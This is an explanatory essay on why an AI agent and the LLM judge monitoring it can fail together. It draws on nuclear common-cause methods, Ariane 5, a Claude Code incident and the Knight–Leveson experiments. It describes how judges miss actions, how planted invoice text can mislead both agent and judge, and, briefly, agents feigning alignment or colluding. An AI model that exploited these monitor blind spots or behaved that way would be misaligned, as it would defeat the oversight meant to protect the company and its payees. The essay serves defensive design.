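# Correlated failure of an AI agent and the judge that monitors it

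## An agent, its judge and the case for two layers

An AI agent is a system that uses a language model and tools to take actions such as paying an invoice, changing a program or sending an email. Some of its actions will be wrong, and a few will do irreversible damage, so companies that run agents put a monitor over them. The monitor may be a person, a rule engine that compares each action with fixed patterns, or a judge, which is a second language model that reads the agent's actions and returns a verdict on each.

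Suppose a company receives 10,000 supplier invoices a month. An agent opens each invoice, compares it with the purchase order and proposes a payment, with an amount and a bank account. A judge reads the proposed payment and returns "allow" or "block". A bad payment is one that a careful accountant would refuse, such as a duplicate, a payment of the wrong amount, or a payment to a thief's account listed on a forged invoice.

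Evidence from coding agents suggests that the judge would stop more bad payments than the obvious alternative, a clerk who approves each one. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a trial in which 1,053 paid testers each met one plainly dangerous command among routine requests for approval. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, while Anthropic's judge blocked 89% of the same ones. The testers were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic sells the product, so the gap may well be narrower where people have their own money at stake. But the testers' catch rate also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts, and a clerk with 10,000 payments to approve would have the same problem.

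### Why the agent counts as a layer

A layer is one of several defences, any of which can stop a given harm. The judge is clearly a layer. The agent is one too, because its developer trained the underlying model to refuse fraud and stay within its authority, and because the company's instructions forbid payment to any account that is not in the supplier register. When a forged invoice arrives, a sound agent declines to propose the payment, so the judge has nothing to stop. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) likewise lists better alignment of the model and a monitor that can pause the session as separate safeguards under the heading of defence in depth.

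Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four reasons the first layer can fail, and all four could arise in the payments office. An overeager agent finds an overdue invoice without an approval and uses a manager's stored password to approve it. An agent makes an honest mistake when it reads a credit note as a bill. In a prompt injection, text planted in the invoice file gets the agent to send the payment to a new bank account. A misaligned agent pursues a goal of its own, though Anthropic wrote that it did not currently see this in practice. Planted text deserves particular attention because a judge that reads the same invoice file is exposed to it too.

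### Blocking and reviewing

A judge can review a payment before or after it is sent. *ScopeJudge* (2026), a study of judges for agents that do offensive security work, formally defines the two kinds of judge. A post-hoc judge receives the whole finished run and returns a verdict on every action in it. A pre-execution judge receives only the steps so far and the next proposed action. The post-hoc judge has more information, but it cannot prevent the actions it reviews. OpenAI's monitoring of its internal coding agents was post-hoc when SecurityBrief New Zealand described it. The system reviewed each interaction within 30 minutes of its completion.

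Auditors make the same distinction between preventive and detective controls. The US Government Accountability Office's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), which covers improper payments, emphasizes preventive controls. The invoice judge is a blocking judge for the same reason: money transferred to a thief's account is hard to recover.

A blocking judge needs a rule for what happens when it breaks down. The guard in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) blocks the action whenever the judge times out, returns an error or gives an invalid answer. This protects against a judge that stops working, but not against one that keeps answering promptly and wrongly.

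### Misses and false alarms

A layer's miss rate is the share of bad actions it lets through, and its false-alarm rate is the share of good actions it flags or blocks. Anthropic's post on the design of auto mode gives both rates for a two-stage judge. The first stage, a quick filter instructed to err towards blocking, missed 6.6% of real overeager actions and blocked 8.5% of ordinary traffic. Adding a slower second stage that re-examined whatever the filter had flagged reduced false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. Anyone who operates a judge makes this trade-off between misses and false alarms, whether or not they realize it.

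The 17% also comes from only 52 actions, and nine misses in 52 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 9% to 30%. A judge's miss rate also depends on which bad actions it is tested on. The same two-stage judge missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

### Defence in depth and the multiplication argument

The case for a second layer draws on defence in depth, the practice of placing several protections between a hazard and the people it could hurt, so that harm requires all of them to fail. The International Atomic Energy Agency's main text on the subject, *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), sets out five levels for a reactor, from conservative design at the first to off-site emergency response at the fifth. Each level comes into play if the one before it fails. Researchers have since applied the idea to AI. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*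 (2025) argues for it on the ground that no single safety technique guarantees enough safety, and then examines whether the available techniques fail in the same ways.

If 2% of the payments the agent proposes are bad and the judge misses 10% of bad payments, then 0.2% of all proposed payments are bad and still go out (0.02 × 0.10 = 0.002). For 10,000 invoices, the judge cuts the number of bad payments that go out from 200 to 20. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the general rule that if the layers fail independently, the probability that an attack succeeds is the product of their miss rates.

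It helps to write out what the invoice calculation needs:

P(bad payment goes out) = P(agent proposes a bad payment) × P(judge misses it, given that this agent proposed it)

This holds for any agent and any judge, independent or not, but the second factor has to be the judge's miss rate on this agent's own errors. If the 10% comes from a test set, there is some reason to expect the rate on those errors to be higher. Training has already removed many of the bad payments that a language model recognises easily, so those that remain are more likely to be hard for the judge, which is also a language model, to spot. If the judge misses 60% of them, 120 bad payments go out each month, and the second layer has removed 40% of the losses rather than the 90% the operator expected. Anthropic similarly warns readers not to take its own judge's miss rate, which stood at 7% after a round of attacks by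 the safety company Apollo Research, as the rate on real traffic.

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tests the multiplication argument on 560 agent actions that a monitor ought to block. A rule engine missed 13.4% of them and a judge missed 10.5%. If their errors were independent, the two together would have missed about 1.4%, and they missed 1.3%. Two judges that each missed 10.5% would by the same calculation have missed 1.1% together, but they missed 5.2%, nearly five times as much. Yang's layers are all monitors reading actions written for the test, so the result applies to an agent and its judge only by analogy. The analogy is still worrying, because an agent and a judge that both run on language models are more like the two judges than like the judge and the rule engine. Some designs even use one model for both jobs. In the judge configuration that *OperAItor* (2026)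 tests for running chemical plants, a second call to the same model reviews each proposal, and the paper notes that the two calls may make correlated errors.

Adding a layer can raise false alarms even as it reduces misses, because any one layer can hold up a good payment, while a harm gets through only if every layer misses it. *AgentTrust* (2026) added a judge to a rule engine and cut misses from 5.4% to 0.8% on its internal benchmark, while false alarms rose from 2.3% to 9.0%. So a second layer delays more good payments whether or not its misses are independent of the first layer's.

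Nuclear engineers emphasized independence from the start. The IAEA text calls the independence of the levels a key element, and describes how a fire, flood or earthquake can defeat it by both causing an accident and disabling the means of coping with it. This is a common-cause failure, in which two or more components fail from one shared cause. Engineers measure it with the beta factor, the fraction of a component's failures that come from a cause which also makes its partner fail. A textbook chapter, GlobalSpec's *Nuclear Safety*, describes complete independence as an objective that cannot be met in every accident sequence.

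### Four states of the pair

So far we have assumed that the miss rates are constant. In practice, a layer can get worse over time because a supplier updates a model, someone edits the instructions, or a new kind of invoice arrives. A layer is degraded when it performs materially worse than it did when the operator accepted it. With two layers, there are four combinations of degraded and not degraded.

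The table gives invented but plausible numbers for them. Bad payments make up 2% of what a sound agent proposes and 10% of what a degraded one proposes. A sound judge misses 10% of bad payments and a degraded one misses 80%. The false alarm rate is always 0.4%. Flags are all the payments the judge blocks, rightly or wrongly, in a month of 10,000 payments.

| State | Bad payments proposed | Flags | Bad payments made | What the operator sees |
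|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sound | 200 | 219 | 20 | A steady, low number of flags, most of them correct |
| Agent degraded, judge sound | 1,000 | 936 | 100 | Flags rise fourfold, and spot checks confirm them |
| Agent sound, judge degraded | 200 | 79 | 160 | Flags fall, which is easy to read as good news |
| Both degraded | 1,000 | 236 | 800 | About the usual number of flags |

A judge can also degrade by becoming too strict. It then flags more payments even though the agent is working properly, and the operator has to read the flagged payments to find out whether the agent or the judge has changed.

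In money alone, the last row is worse than the two above it combined. A degraded agent adds 80 bad payments a month to the normal 20, a degraded judge adds 140, and both at once add 780. This would hardly matter if the layers degraded independently. If each were degraded in one month out of fifty, both would be degraded by chance in the same month only once in 2,500 months, or about once in two centuries. With a shared cause that always degrades both, it would happen in one month out of fifty, or about once every four years.

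The other difference is one of kind. When only the agent is degraded, the judge's flags show it. When both are degraded, protection has gone and so has the means of knowing that it has gone. A standard correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, shows how completely. It recovers the true rate of bad payments from the rate of flags:

true rate = (flag rate − false alarm rate) ÷ (1 − miss rate − false alarm rate)

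An operator who sees 236 flags and still believes that the judge misses 10% computes (0.0236 − 0.004) ÷ 0.896, or 2.2%, when the real figure is 10%. The formula is sound, but it requires the judge's miss rate, which the operator cannot get from the dashboard.

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes an extreme case from a deployed agent that takes food and drink orders. Its automatic gate flagged none of 100 test conversations, although human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. When a gate catches nothing and its flag rate is zero, the estimator breaks down and no correction can recover the true rate. The judge's written comments had often mentioned such defects, but the developers had connected the gate only to crashes and a few fixed checks, so the comments never reached it. Nothing in the case suggests that a single cause degraded both the agent and the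 judge, but it is a real example of a faulty agent receiving a clean report, which people discovered only by reading the transcripts.

### Two alarms or none

Some joint failures set off alarms. The bank may report a run of payments to closed accounts in the same week that the judge fails a routine test on payments that people have already labelled. The operator then has an alarm about each layer and has to decide whether they have one cause or two. In the last row of the table, there may be no alarm at all, because the agent makes more errors but the judge also misses more, so the number of flags stays the same. Only outside evidence will expose such a failure. This is information about the agent's actions that passes through neither the agent nor the judge, such as a bank statement or a supplier's complaint.

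The ordinary responses to a single fault assume that the other layer is sound. If only the agent is degraded, the judge prevents most of the damage during the repair, and a fall in flags from 936 to 219 confirms that the repair has worked. Anthropic's coding agent has part of this response built in. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software stops the model and calls for a human. If only the judge is degraded, the agent's low error rate limits the losses while people check a sample of payments by hand. Both situations are workable because one layer still works, but the IAEA text states that having several elements of defence does not justify continued operation without one of them.

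When the agent and the judge are both degraded, each response loses what it relied on. The rule about three blocks does not fire because the judge is not blocking, and the agent's error rate no longer limits the losses while someone repairs the judge. An operator could complete both repairs and still be evaluating the repaired agent by the verdicts of a judge whose own repair nobody has checked. Before a joint failure happens, the operator has to work out why the right response is more than the two single responses combined, and what the extra part must contain.

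## How to find the causes that agent and judge share

To prepare for a joint failure, an operator has to know what could cause one. Nuclear engineers have had a written procedure for finding such causes since the 1990s, in two handbooks from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). NUREG/CR-5485 covers how to model common-cause failures in risk assessments, and NUREG/CR-6268 covers how to classify the failures that plants report.

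The analyst first defines a group of components that might fail together, then separates the root cause of a possible failure from the coupling factor that would spread it. The analyst uses a standard list of coupling factors to help find ones nobody has noticed, and screens them to choose which deserve detailed work. This method applies to an agent and a judge with few changes.

### Defining the group

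A typical group is a reactor's emergency diesel generators, which supply power when the grid fails. In *Common Cause Component Modeling and Treatment of Cross-Unit Common-Cause Failures*, the NRC concludes that generators from different manufacturers usually belong in one group, because they may have the same design and are likely to share an environment and maintenance practices in any case. Similarly, it would be a mistake to treat an AI judge as independent of the agent just because another company sells it.

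Real differences in design help, but different designs can still share a part. Some reactors have two types of auxiliary feedwater pump, one driven by an electric motor and the other by a turbine. In 1998 both types failed at one plant because of their packing, the material that seals a pump's shaft. The NRC found no further failures across pump types between 2006 and 2020, and it advises against modelling such failures explicitly because there is so little data.

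In the payments office, the group consists of the agent, the judge and anything else that could stop a bad payment, such as a rule engine or a clerk. As with the pumps, it may also help to look at the parts inside each of these. If one text-recognition program converts scanned invoices for both the agent and the judge and misreads an amount, both will work from the same wrong amount even if their models have nothing in common.

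### Root cause and coupling factor

The root cause is the condition that makes a component fail. The coupling factor is the property that exposes other components to the same condition. Suppose someone editing the payment policy types an approval limit of €50,000 instead of €5,000. The typo is the root cause, and the coupling factor is the single policy file that both the agent and the judge load.

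The cause and the coupling factor have different remedies. Correcting the typo ends this particular failure. If the judge has its own copy of the limit, maintained by a different person, the next typo will probably degrade only one layer. Removing a coupling factor also protects against causes that nobody has thought of, whereas correcting causes prevents joint failures only if the operator anticipates every cause.

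The first flight of the European rocket Ariane 5, on 4 June 1996, is an extreme example of a coupling factor defeating a backup. The rocket had two inertial units to measure its attitude and movements. One was active, and if it failed, the main computer would switch to the other, which was on standby. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the two units had identical hardware and software. About 37 seconds into the flight sequence, both stopped almost simultaneously, and the rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded.

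Each unit had tried to convert a number related to horizontal velocity into a format too small to hold it. The developers knew that seven variables were at risk of such an error, but they protected only four. They left the other three, including this one, unprotected because they wanted to keep the processor's workload below 80% and believed that those three could never grow too large. The software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4, and the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the specification. The calculation that failed served no purpose after lift-off. Engineers had kept it running in flight so that Ariane 4 could restart its countdown quickly after a late hold, which it did once, in 1989.

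When the conversion failed, each unit shut itself down, as its specification required. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board traced this rule to a culture of considering only random hardware failures. Shutting down a unit with a broken part is sensible because the other unit is probably still working. But a design error is present in both units, so the rule shut down two units with working hardware. The telemetry was designed on the same assumption, so it could send failure data only from whichever unit failed first. Investigators had to recover the other unit from the debris and read the data from its memory.

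Testing had not exposed the error, because the engineers simulated complete flights with software imitations of both inertial units. An operator makes a similar mistake by testing the agent with a stand-in for the judge, or the judge on made-up proposals.

The European Space Agency's *Ariane 501* (1996), which announced the findings, lists the corrections: turning off the unnecessary calculation after lift-off, stopping the processor from shutting down when it detected a fault, testing the units on real trajectories and reviewing how the rocket managed double failures. These corrections removed the cause and made the response less drastic, but none of them gave the two units different software. The coupling factor, their shared software, remained, so any other design error in it would still be in both units.

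An agent and a judge are less alike than the two inertial units were. Even when they use the same model, they have different instructions and do different tasks, so a shared cause will often degrade one more than the other.

### Coupling factors in the payments office

NUREG/CR-5485 gives design, hardware, function, installation, maintenance and environment as examples of coupling factors. Most of them have an obvious counterpart in a pair of AI systems. The base model and its training correspond to design, and the vendor's serving system (the computers and software that run the model) corresponds to hardware. The harness, the program that gives a model tools, instructions and a memory of the session, corresponds to installation. The policy text defines the function of both the agent and the judge, and the invoices are their environment. Updates and the people who make them count as maintenance.

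The table applies these factors to the invoice example. The causes are invented, and a real operator would list several for each row.

| What both layers share | A possible cause | Effect on agent and judge | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | The model reads "1.250" on a German invoice as one and a quarter | The agent proposes €1.25 instead of €1,250, and the judge finds that the amount matches | Compare the exact model versions, and ask the vendor whether models with different names have a common base |
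| Vendor and serving system | A fault in the serving software makes answers less accurate without causing errors | The agent misreads totals, and the judge returns prompt but unreliable verdicts | Trace each layer's requests to the company and system that run the model, including any reseller |
| Harness and system prompt | A new release reduces how much the model reasons before it answers | The agent skips the purchase order, and the judge skips the supplier register | Compare the full prompt and settings that each layer receives, including inherited defaults |
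| Policy text | An editor adds a zero to the approval limit | The agent proposes large payments without approval, and the judge allows them | Make a test edit and see which layers it reaches |
| Input documents | A forged invoice contains a note that the supplier has changed banks | The agent uses the new account, and the judge accepts the note as an explanation | List which facts the judge takes from the invoice and which from other records |
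| Training signal | The same raters marked full payment for part deliveries as correct | The agent learned to propose these payments, and the judge learned to allow them | Find out which people or models produced the labels for each layer |
| Update schedule | Both layers move to a new model version on the same night | Both change at once, and neither can serve as a fixed point for assessing the other | Look through the deployment logs for changes on the same day |
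| Responsible team | One engineer believes that freight charges never need a purchase order | The belief ends up in the agent's instructions and in the judge's test cases | Record who wrote, approved and tested each layer |

Some of these factors are much easier to remove than others. A company can give the judge its own policy file in an afternoon, and can stagger updates if it accepts some delay. A shared base model is harder to address, because models from different families also make some of the same errors. Shared input documents are harder still, because the judge has to see some of an invoice to assess the payment. But it can take the bank account details from the supplier register, which a forged invoice cannot alter.

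### Screening the list

Most agent-judge pairs will share something in nearly every row, so the operator has to decide which rows matter. Nuclear analysts usually screen shared causes by judgement first and then with deliberately pessimistic numbers. The first step takes considerable judgement. The NRC points out that the industry's standard requires analysts to consider factors such as design and maintenance, but that they have no guidance on how to weigh them.

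A useful test for each cause in the invoice pair is whether it makes the judge worse at catching the same errors it produces in the agent. An outage at a shared vendor affects both layers, but no payments go out if the system blocks them whenever the judge fails to answer. If a cause makes the agent propose duplicates and makes the judge worse at checking bank accounts, the judge will still catch most of the duplicates. The extra zero in the approval limit is worse than either because it causes the agent's error and also keeps the judge from catching it.

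The numerical screen uses the beta factor, β. With the earlier figures for the payments office (80 extra bad payments a month from a degraded agent, 140 from a degraded judge, 780 from both) and each layer again degraded in one month out of fifty, the average number of extra bad payments a month is:

from single failures: 0.02 × (1 − β) × (80 + 140) = 4.4 × (1 − β)

from shared causes: 0.02 × β × 780 = 15.6 × β

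Shared causes and single failures account for equal numbers of bad payments when β is 0.22. With a β of 0.1, shared causes account for 1.6 bad payments a month and single failures for 4.0. With a β of 0.5, the figures are 7.8 and 2.2. The calculation leaves out chance coincidences and assumes that a joint failure lasts no longer than a single one, though it is likely to last longer because the flags will not reveal it. An operator with costs like these who cannot show that β is below about 0.2 should therefore work on the shared causes first.

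A single β also averages over very different causes. A bad edit to a shared policy file reaches both the agent and the judge every time, whereas a bug in the code that reads the judge's verdicts never affects the agent. *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method* (Wishart, Kiper and Beckton, 2026) examines a method from the nuclear industry that addresses this by explicitly including failure causes in the estimate.

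Any such estimate needs records of past failures, and those records may not show what two failures have in common. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI, 2026) cautions that the causes listed in industry reports and databases may be proximate causes, the last step before the failure, rather than root causes. Suppose one incident ticket at the company lists the cause as a missing rule on credit notes in the agent's instructions, and another lists the same rule as missing from the judge's instructions. These look like separate faults until someone asks why the rule was missing and learns that a colleague had shortened both prompts to save money.

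EPRI also describes how hard it is to assign one cause to each event, and suggests that a database could hold several weighted causes instead. An incident ticket can easily do the same. Tracing causes too far back isn't useful, because many faults eventually lead to something as general as the company's budget. A sensible place to stop is the earliest cause that the operator could change.

### The Claude Code incident of spring 2026

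The table can be applied to three changes that Anthropic documented after an incident. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, its postmortem of 23 April 2026, traces weeks of complaints to these changes. They affected the coding agent Claude Code; the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building other agents; and Cowork, an agent for general office work. They did not affect the API, through which customers call the models directly.

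On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which governs how long a model thinks before it answers, from high to medium. It reversed this on 7 April after users complained. On 26 March, it released a change that was supposed to delete old reasoning once from any session idle for more than an hour. A bug caused the deletion to repeat at every turn for the rest of the session, so the model kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April. Both changes affected Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6.

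The third change, on 16 April, added an instruction to the system prompt that limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final response, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. Anthropic later removed the prompt's lines one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

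The postmortem is about agents, and Anthropic did not report on any judge, so the claims below about judges are inferences from which products the changes affected. Suppose the payments agent ran on the Agent SDK during those weeks. The company might have paired it with any of four judges.

| Judge (inferred exposure) | Lower effort, 4 March to 7 April | Lost reasoning, 26 March to 10 April | Length limit, 16 to 20 April |
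|---|---|---|---|
| Built on the Agent SDK, one long session | Exposed | Exposed after an idle hour | Exposed |
| Built on the Agent SDK, new session for each payment | Exposed | Not exposed | Exposed |
| Same model as the agent, called through the API | Not exposed | Not exposed | Not exposed |
| Another vendor's model in separate software | Not exposed | Not exposed | Not exposed |

The first two rows assume that the judge used the toolkit's default effort and prompt. A developer who had set both explicitly would probably have avoided the first and third changes. Anthropic also names the three products together without saying which change affected which product, so the effect on a judge built on the SDK is less certain than the table implies.

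The last two rows are the same. The judge's exposure in this incident depended on whether it shared the agent's harness, so a judge from another vendor would have given no more protection than the agent's own model called through the API. A fault in the model itself or in Anthropic's serving system would have exposed the first three judges and spared only the fourth. So no single difference between agent and judge protects against every cause in the table of shared causes.

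The 3% drop is small, and a coding score is weak evidence of how well a model judges invoices. But the drop occurred in two versions of the model, which suggests that an operator with an agent on Opus 4.7 and a judge on Opus 4.6 would have had little protection if both had received that prompt. Anthropic also introduced the length limit on the same day as Opus 4.7, and when a prompt and a model change together, it is harder to tell which one caused a change in quality.

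Anthropic's own checks were slow to find the problems. The deletion bug passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test, and two unrelated internal experiments made it hard to reproduce. The changes reached different users at different times, so the complaints looked at first like normal variation. The outside evidence came from users, whose feedback and specific examples Anthropic credits with making it possible to identify and fix the faults.

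### Comparing the ways that training can fail

The training signal is hard for an operator to check, because a company that buys its models rarely knows in detail how the vendor trained them. The operator can still make a more general comparison. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, by Leonard Dung and Florian Mai, has a grid of seven AI safety techniques and seven failure modes, which are conditions under which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing. Each column shows which techniques could fail together under one condition.

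Three of the techniques are easy to apply to present-day models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people's ratings steer the model towards good behaviour. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, another model supplies the ratings. In weak-to-strong generalization, a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model. Dung and Mai find all three vulnerable to the same five conditions:

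- AI capabilities advance suddenly or go far beyond the human level.
- A model learns early in its training to feign good behaviour.
- Training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in general.
- Checking an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- A model generalizes from its safety training in a dangerous way when it meets new situations.

The two techniques that involve several AI systems are also vulnerable to collusion between those systems. Other combinations of techniques share far fewer failure conditions. Dung and Mai recommend research on combining debate, in which two models argue opposite sides before a human judge, with representation engineering, in which developers directly alter a model's internal activity. Dangerous generalization is the only condition marked against both in the grid.

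Dung and Mai left monitoring out of their analysis, so the grid has no row for a judge. But a judge is also a trained model, and if the vendor used human feedback to train both it and the agent, the same row would apply to both. Each condition in that row is then a candidate for the list of shared causes. The condition about checking is especially important because a judge helps most where checking a payment is easier than preparing it, which is true of comparing an account number with the supplier register but much less true of deciding whether a consultant's bill is reasonable.

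A mark in the grid means only that a technique could fail. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it contains no measurements. Their text also contradicts the grid on iterated amplification, in which a person divides a task into easier parts for weaker models. The grid shows this technique as not prone to deception or collusion, but Dung and Mai write that it may be prone to both. Their method is useful for adding candidates to the list, but it cannot show how often a shared condition would make both layers miss the same payment.

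### Cascades

A judge can also get worse at its job through a cascade, in which nothing acts on the judge directly but a change in the agent takes the agent's output outside what the judge handles well. The Ariane 5 accident involved both a shared cause and a cascade. The inertial units failed from a shared cause, since each made the same error independently of the other. The loss of guidance then cascaded to the engine nozzles, which swung to their extreme positions although nobody found a fault in them.

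Suppose the payments agent gets a new model and starts combining forty invoices into one batch payment. The operator had tested the judge only on single payments, and the judge overlooks duplicates inside a batch. The judge would still get the same score on the original test, but its miss rate on the agent's actual proposals would be higher. OpenAI said in September 2026 that its model GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable, which is a reminder that a new agent model can make an unchanged judge less effective.

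The length limit in Claude Code could have had the same effect. A judge that called its model through the API did not receive the new prompt, but it may have relied on the agent's explanations between tool calls, which the prompt had cut to 25 words. "Not exposed" in the table of judges therefore means only that the judge did not share the cause, and it could still have failed through a cascade.

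A cascade needs a different remedy from a shared cause. In a cascade, restoring the old agent also fixes the judge, because the judge receives familiar proposals again. If a bad policy file has degraded both layers, restoring the agent's copy does not fix the judge. Buying the judge from a different vendor does not prevent cascades, because even a judge that shares nothing with the agent can receive output it was never tested on. The table of shared causes will not reveal cascades, so before each change to the agent the operator should also ask how the judge's input will change. One way to find out is to run the new agent on last month's invoices and have people check a sample of the judge's verdicts.

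A cascade can also run from the judge to the agent. If the company uses the judge's verdicts to train the agent, a judge that has become too lenient will reward bad payments, and the agent will learn to propose more of them. Repairing the judge will not fix the agent, which keeps what it has learned until someone retrains it or restores an earlier version.

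## Whether separately built layers fail independently

If the operator removed every coupling factor in the table of shared causes, the agent and the judge would come from different companies, run in different software and follow policies written by different people. It seems reasonable to expect two such systems to fail independently. Software engineers expected the same of N-version programming, a technique from the 1970s in which several teams write the same program without contact and a voter takes the majority output.

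*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes two systems that already used a simple form of multi-version programming. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected itself if their outputs differed by too much. Swedish State Railways ran two signalling programs around Gothenburg and turned the signals red when the results differed. The invoice judge does much the same job as the second signalling program, since its rejection stops the payment.

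### An experiment with 27 programs

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They asked students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, to each write a program from the same specification. The program reads simulated radar echoes and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students worked alone and were told not to discuss the project. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the screening would not filter out a mistake common to many of them. This produced 27 programs, nine from Virginia and eighteen from Irvine.

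The researchers ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared their results with those of a heavily tested reference program. A program failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 results differed from the reference. Even by this strict standard, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs.

Independence makes a definite prediction about how often programs should fail together. If their failure rates are p₁, p₂ and so on, the probability that none fails on an input is

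P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇)

If P₀ is the probability that no program fails on an input and P₁ is the probability that exactly one fails, then two or more fail with probability 1 − P₀ − P₁. If the programs failed independently at the rates Knight and Leveson measured, this would happen on about 126 inputs in a million. Two or more programs actually failed on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed at once.

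Some pairs were far worse than this average. Version 7, from Virginia, failed on 71 of the million inputs. Version 12, from Irvine, failed on all 71, although it failed on only 427 inputs in total. As a backup for version 7, version 12 would have been wrong every time it was needed, even though it was right on 99.96% of all inputs. Version 24, by contrast, failed on 260 inputs but never on the same input as any Virginia program. A single figure for a pool of programs, or of AI models, is therefore a poor guide to how often a particular pair will fail together.

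Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, and about half of them involved more than one program. In one case, programmers had to check whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot one of the two angles. That mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed every time the second did.

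Programs with the same fault did not always fail together. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, but this mistake made two or more programs fail together on only eight inputs. Programs also failed together because of faults that looked unrelated. An operator who checks the agent's and the judge's instructions for mistakes they share will therefore find some causes of joint failure, but cannot tell from those mistakes how often the two will fail together.

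### The criticism and the reply

The experiment drew years of criticism, most of it from Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and his former students. Knight and Leveson quoted the objections and answered them one by one in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

Avizienis argued that Knight and Leveson's programs were developed casually and that a rigorous process would have eliminated most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied that their programs failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, compared with 27% in one of the UCLA experiments, though they conceded that UCLA might have chosen unusually difficult inputs. They added that nobody had run a controlled comparison of development methods.

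The critics also pointed to a later UCLA experiment with six programs. The teams removed 82 faults before accepting the programs, and only one pair of those faults was identical. Knight and Leveson answered that independence is a claim about failures, and that UCLA had counted faults without testing whether the programs failed independently. They also noted that UCLA's 64-page specification prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the programmers little room to differ.

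One of the former students, Mark Joseph, objected that two wrong programs do harm only if they give the same wrong answer. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that gives no answer has also failed, and that comparing the outputs element by element did not change their results. Joseph's objection is stronger for payments than for missile control, because a blocked payment is a safe outcome. If the agent and the judge both misread an invoice but arrive at different amounts, the judge will probably block the payment, so the danger is that they make the same mistake.

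Knight and Leveson, who rejected the assumption that separately written programs fail independently, had the stronger case. A group led by David Eckhardt of NASA, which included one of their critics, repeated the analysis on 20 programs from four universities and also rejected the assumption. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, which reports that work, notes that the success of redundant hardware does not automatically carry over to software. The dispute continued, and years later Michael Lyu, another of the critics, still called fault correlation "debatable" in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, written with Cai and Vouk.

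In Knight and Leveson's experiment, the average failure rate fell from 0.0007 for one program to 0.00004 for three programs with a majority vote, roughly a seventeenfold improvement. If the programs had failed independently, the rate calculated from the published failure counts would have been about 0.000001. Someone who assumed independence would therefore have expected a system about forty times more reliable than the real one. The extra programs were still worth having, and Knight and Leveson never claimed otherwise.

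### Why people who work apart fail together

Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people working separately make mistakes in the same places. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had already expressed this idea as a formula in 1985. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) applies it to AI systems that write and check software.

Imagine all the programs that programmers might write from one specification. For any input x, let θ(x) be the share of those programs that fail on it, which is a measure of how hard x is. Now pick two programs at random. Their authors worked separately, so on this particular input the failures are independent and both programs fail with probability θ(x)². To get the overall rate of joint failure, take the average over all inputs:

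P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The last step rearranges the definition of variance. (E[θ])² is the rate at which both programs would fail together if they failed independently. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. So whenever some inputs are harder than others, two programs from the same population will fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

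Suppose θ is 0.01 on 90% of inputs and 0.5 on the other 10%. Then:

average failure rate of one program: 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.059

joint rate if failures were independent: 0.059² = 0.0035

actual joint rate: 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.5² = 0.0251

Both programs fail on about 2.5% of inputs, but if their failures were independent, this would happen on only 0.35%. The second program fails on 5.9% of inputs overall, but on 43% of the inputs where the first fails. This is because 85% of the first program's failures are on the hard inputs, where the second fails half the time.

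The formula also shows how better work can make failures more correlated. If the programmers eliminate every failure on the easy inputs, each program's failure rate drops from 5.9% to 5%, but the joint rate stays at 2.5%, so the second program now fails on half of the first one's failures. Knight and Leveson suggested that something similar happens during development, because compilers and tests may catch the faults peculiar to one program and leave the shared ones. The UCLA figures fit this, though the numbers are tiny. Further testing of the six accepted programs uncovered five more faults, two of which were identical.

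Running one model twice is the extreme case. If a model always gives the same answer to the same input, θ(x) is either 0 or 1, so θ² equals θ and the second run fails every time the first does. Real models vary somewhat from run to run, and a second run helps only because of that variation.

### Methods that find different inputs hard

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that both programs come from the same population. In 1989, Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model to two populations that use different methods, each with its own difficulty function:

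P(both fail) = E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

A covariance can be negative, unlike a variance. This happens when the inputs that are hard for method A tend to be easy for method B, and the two methods then fail together less often than independence predicts.

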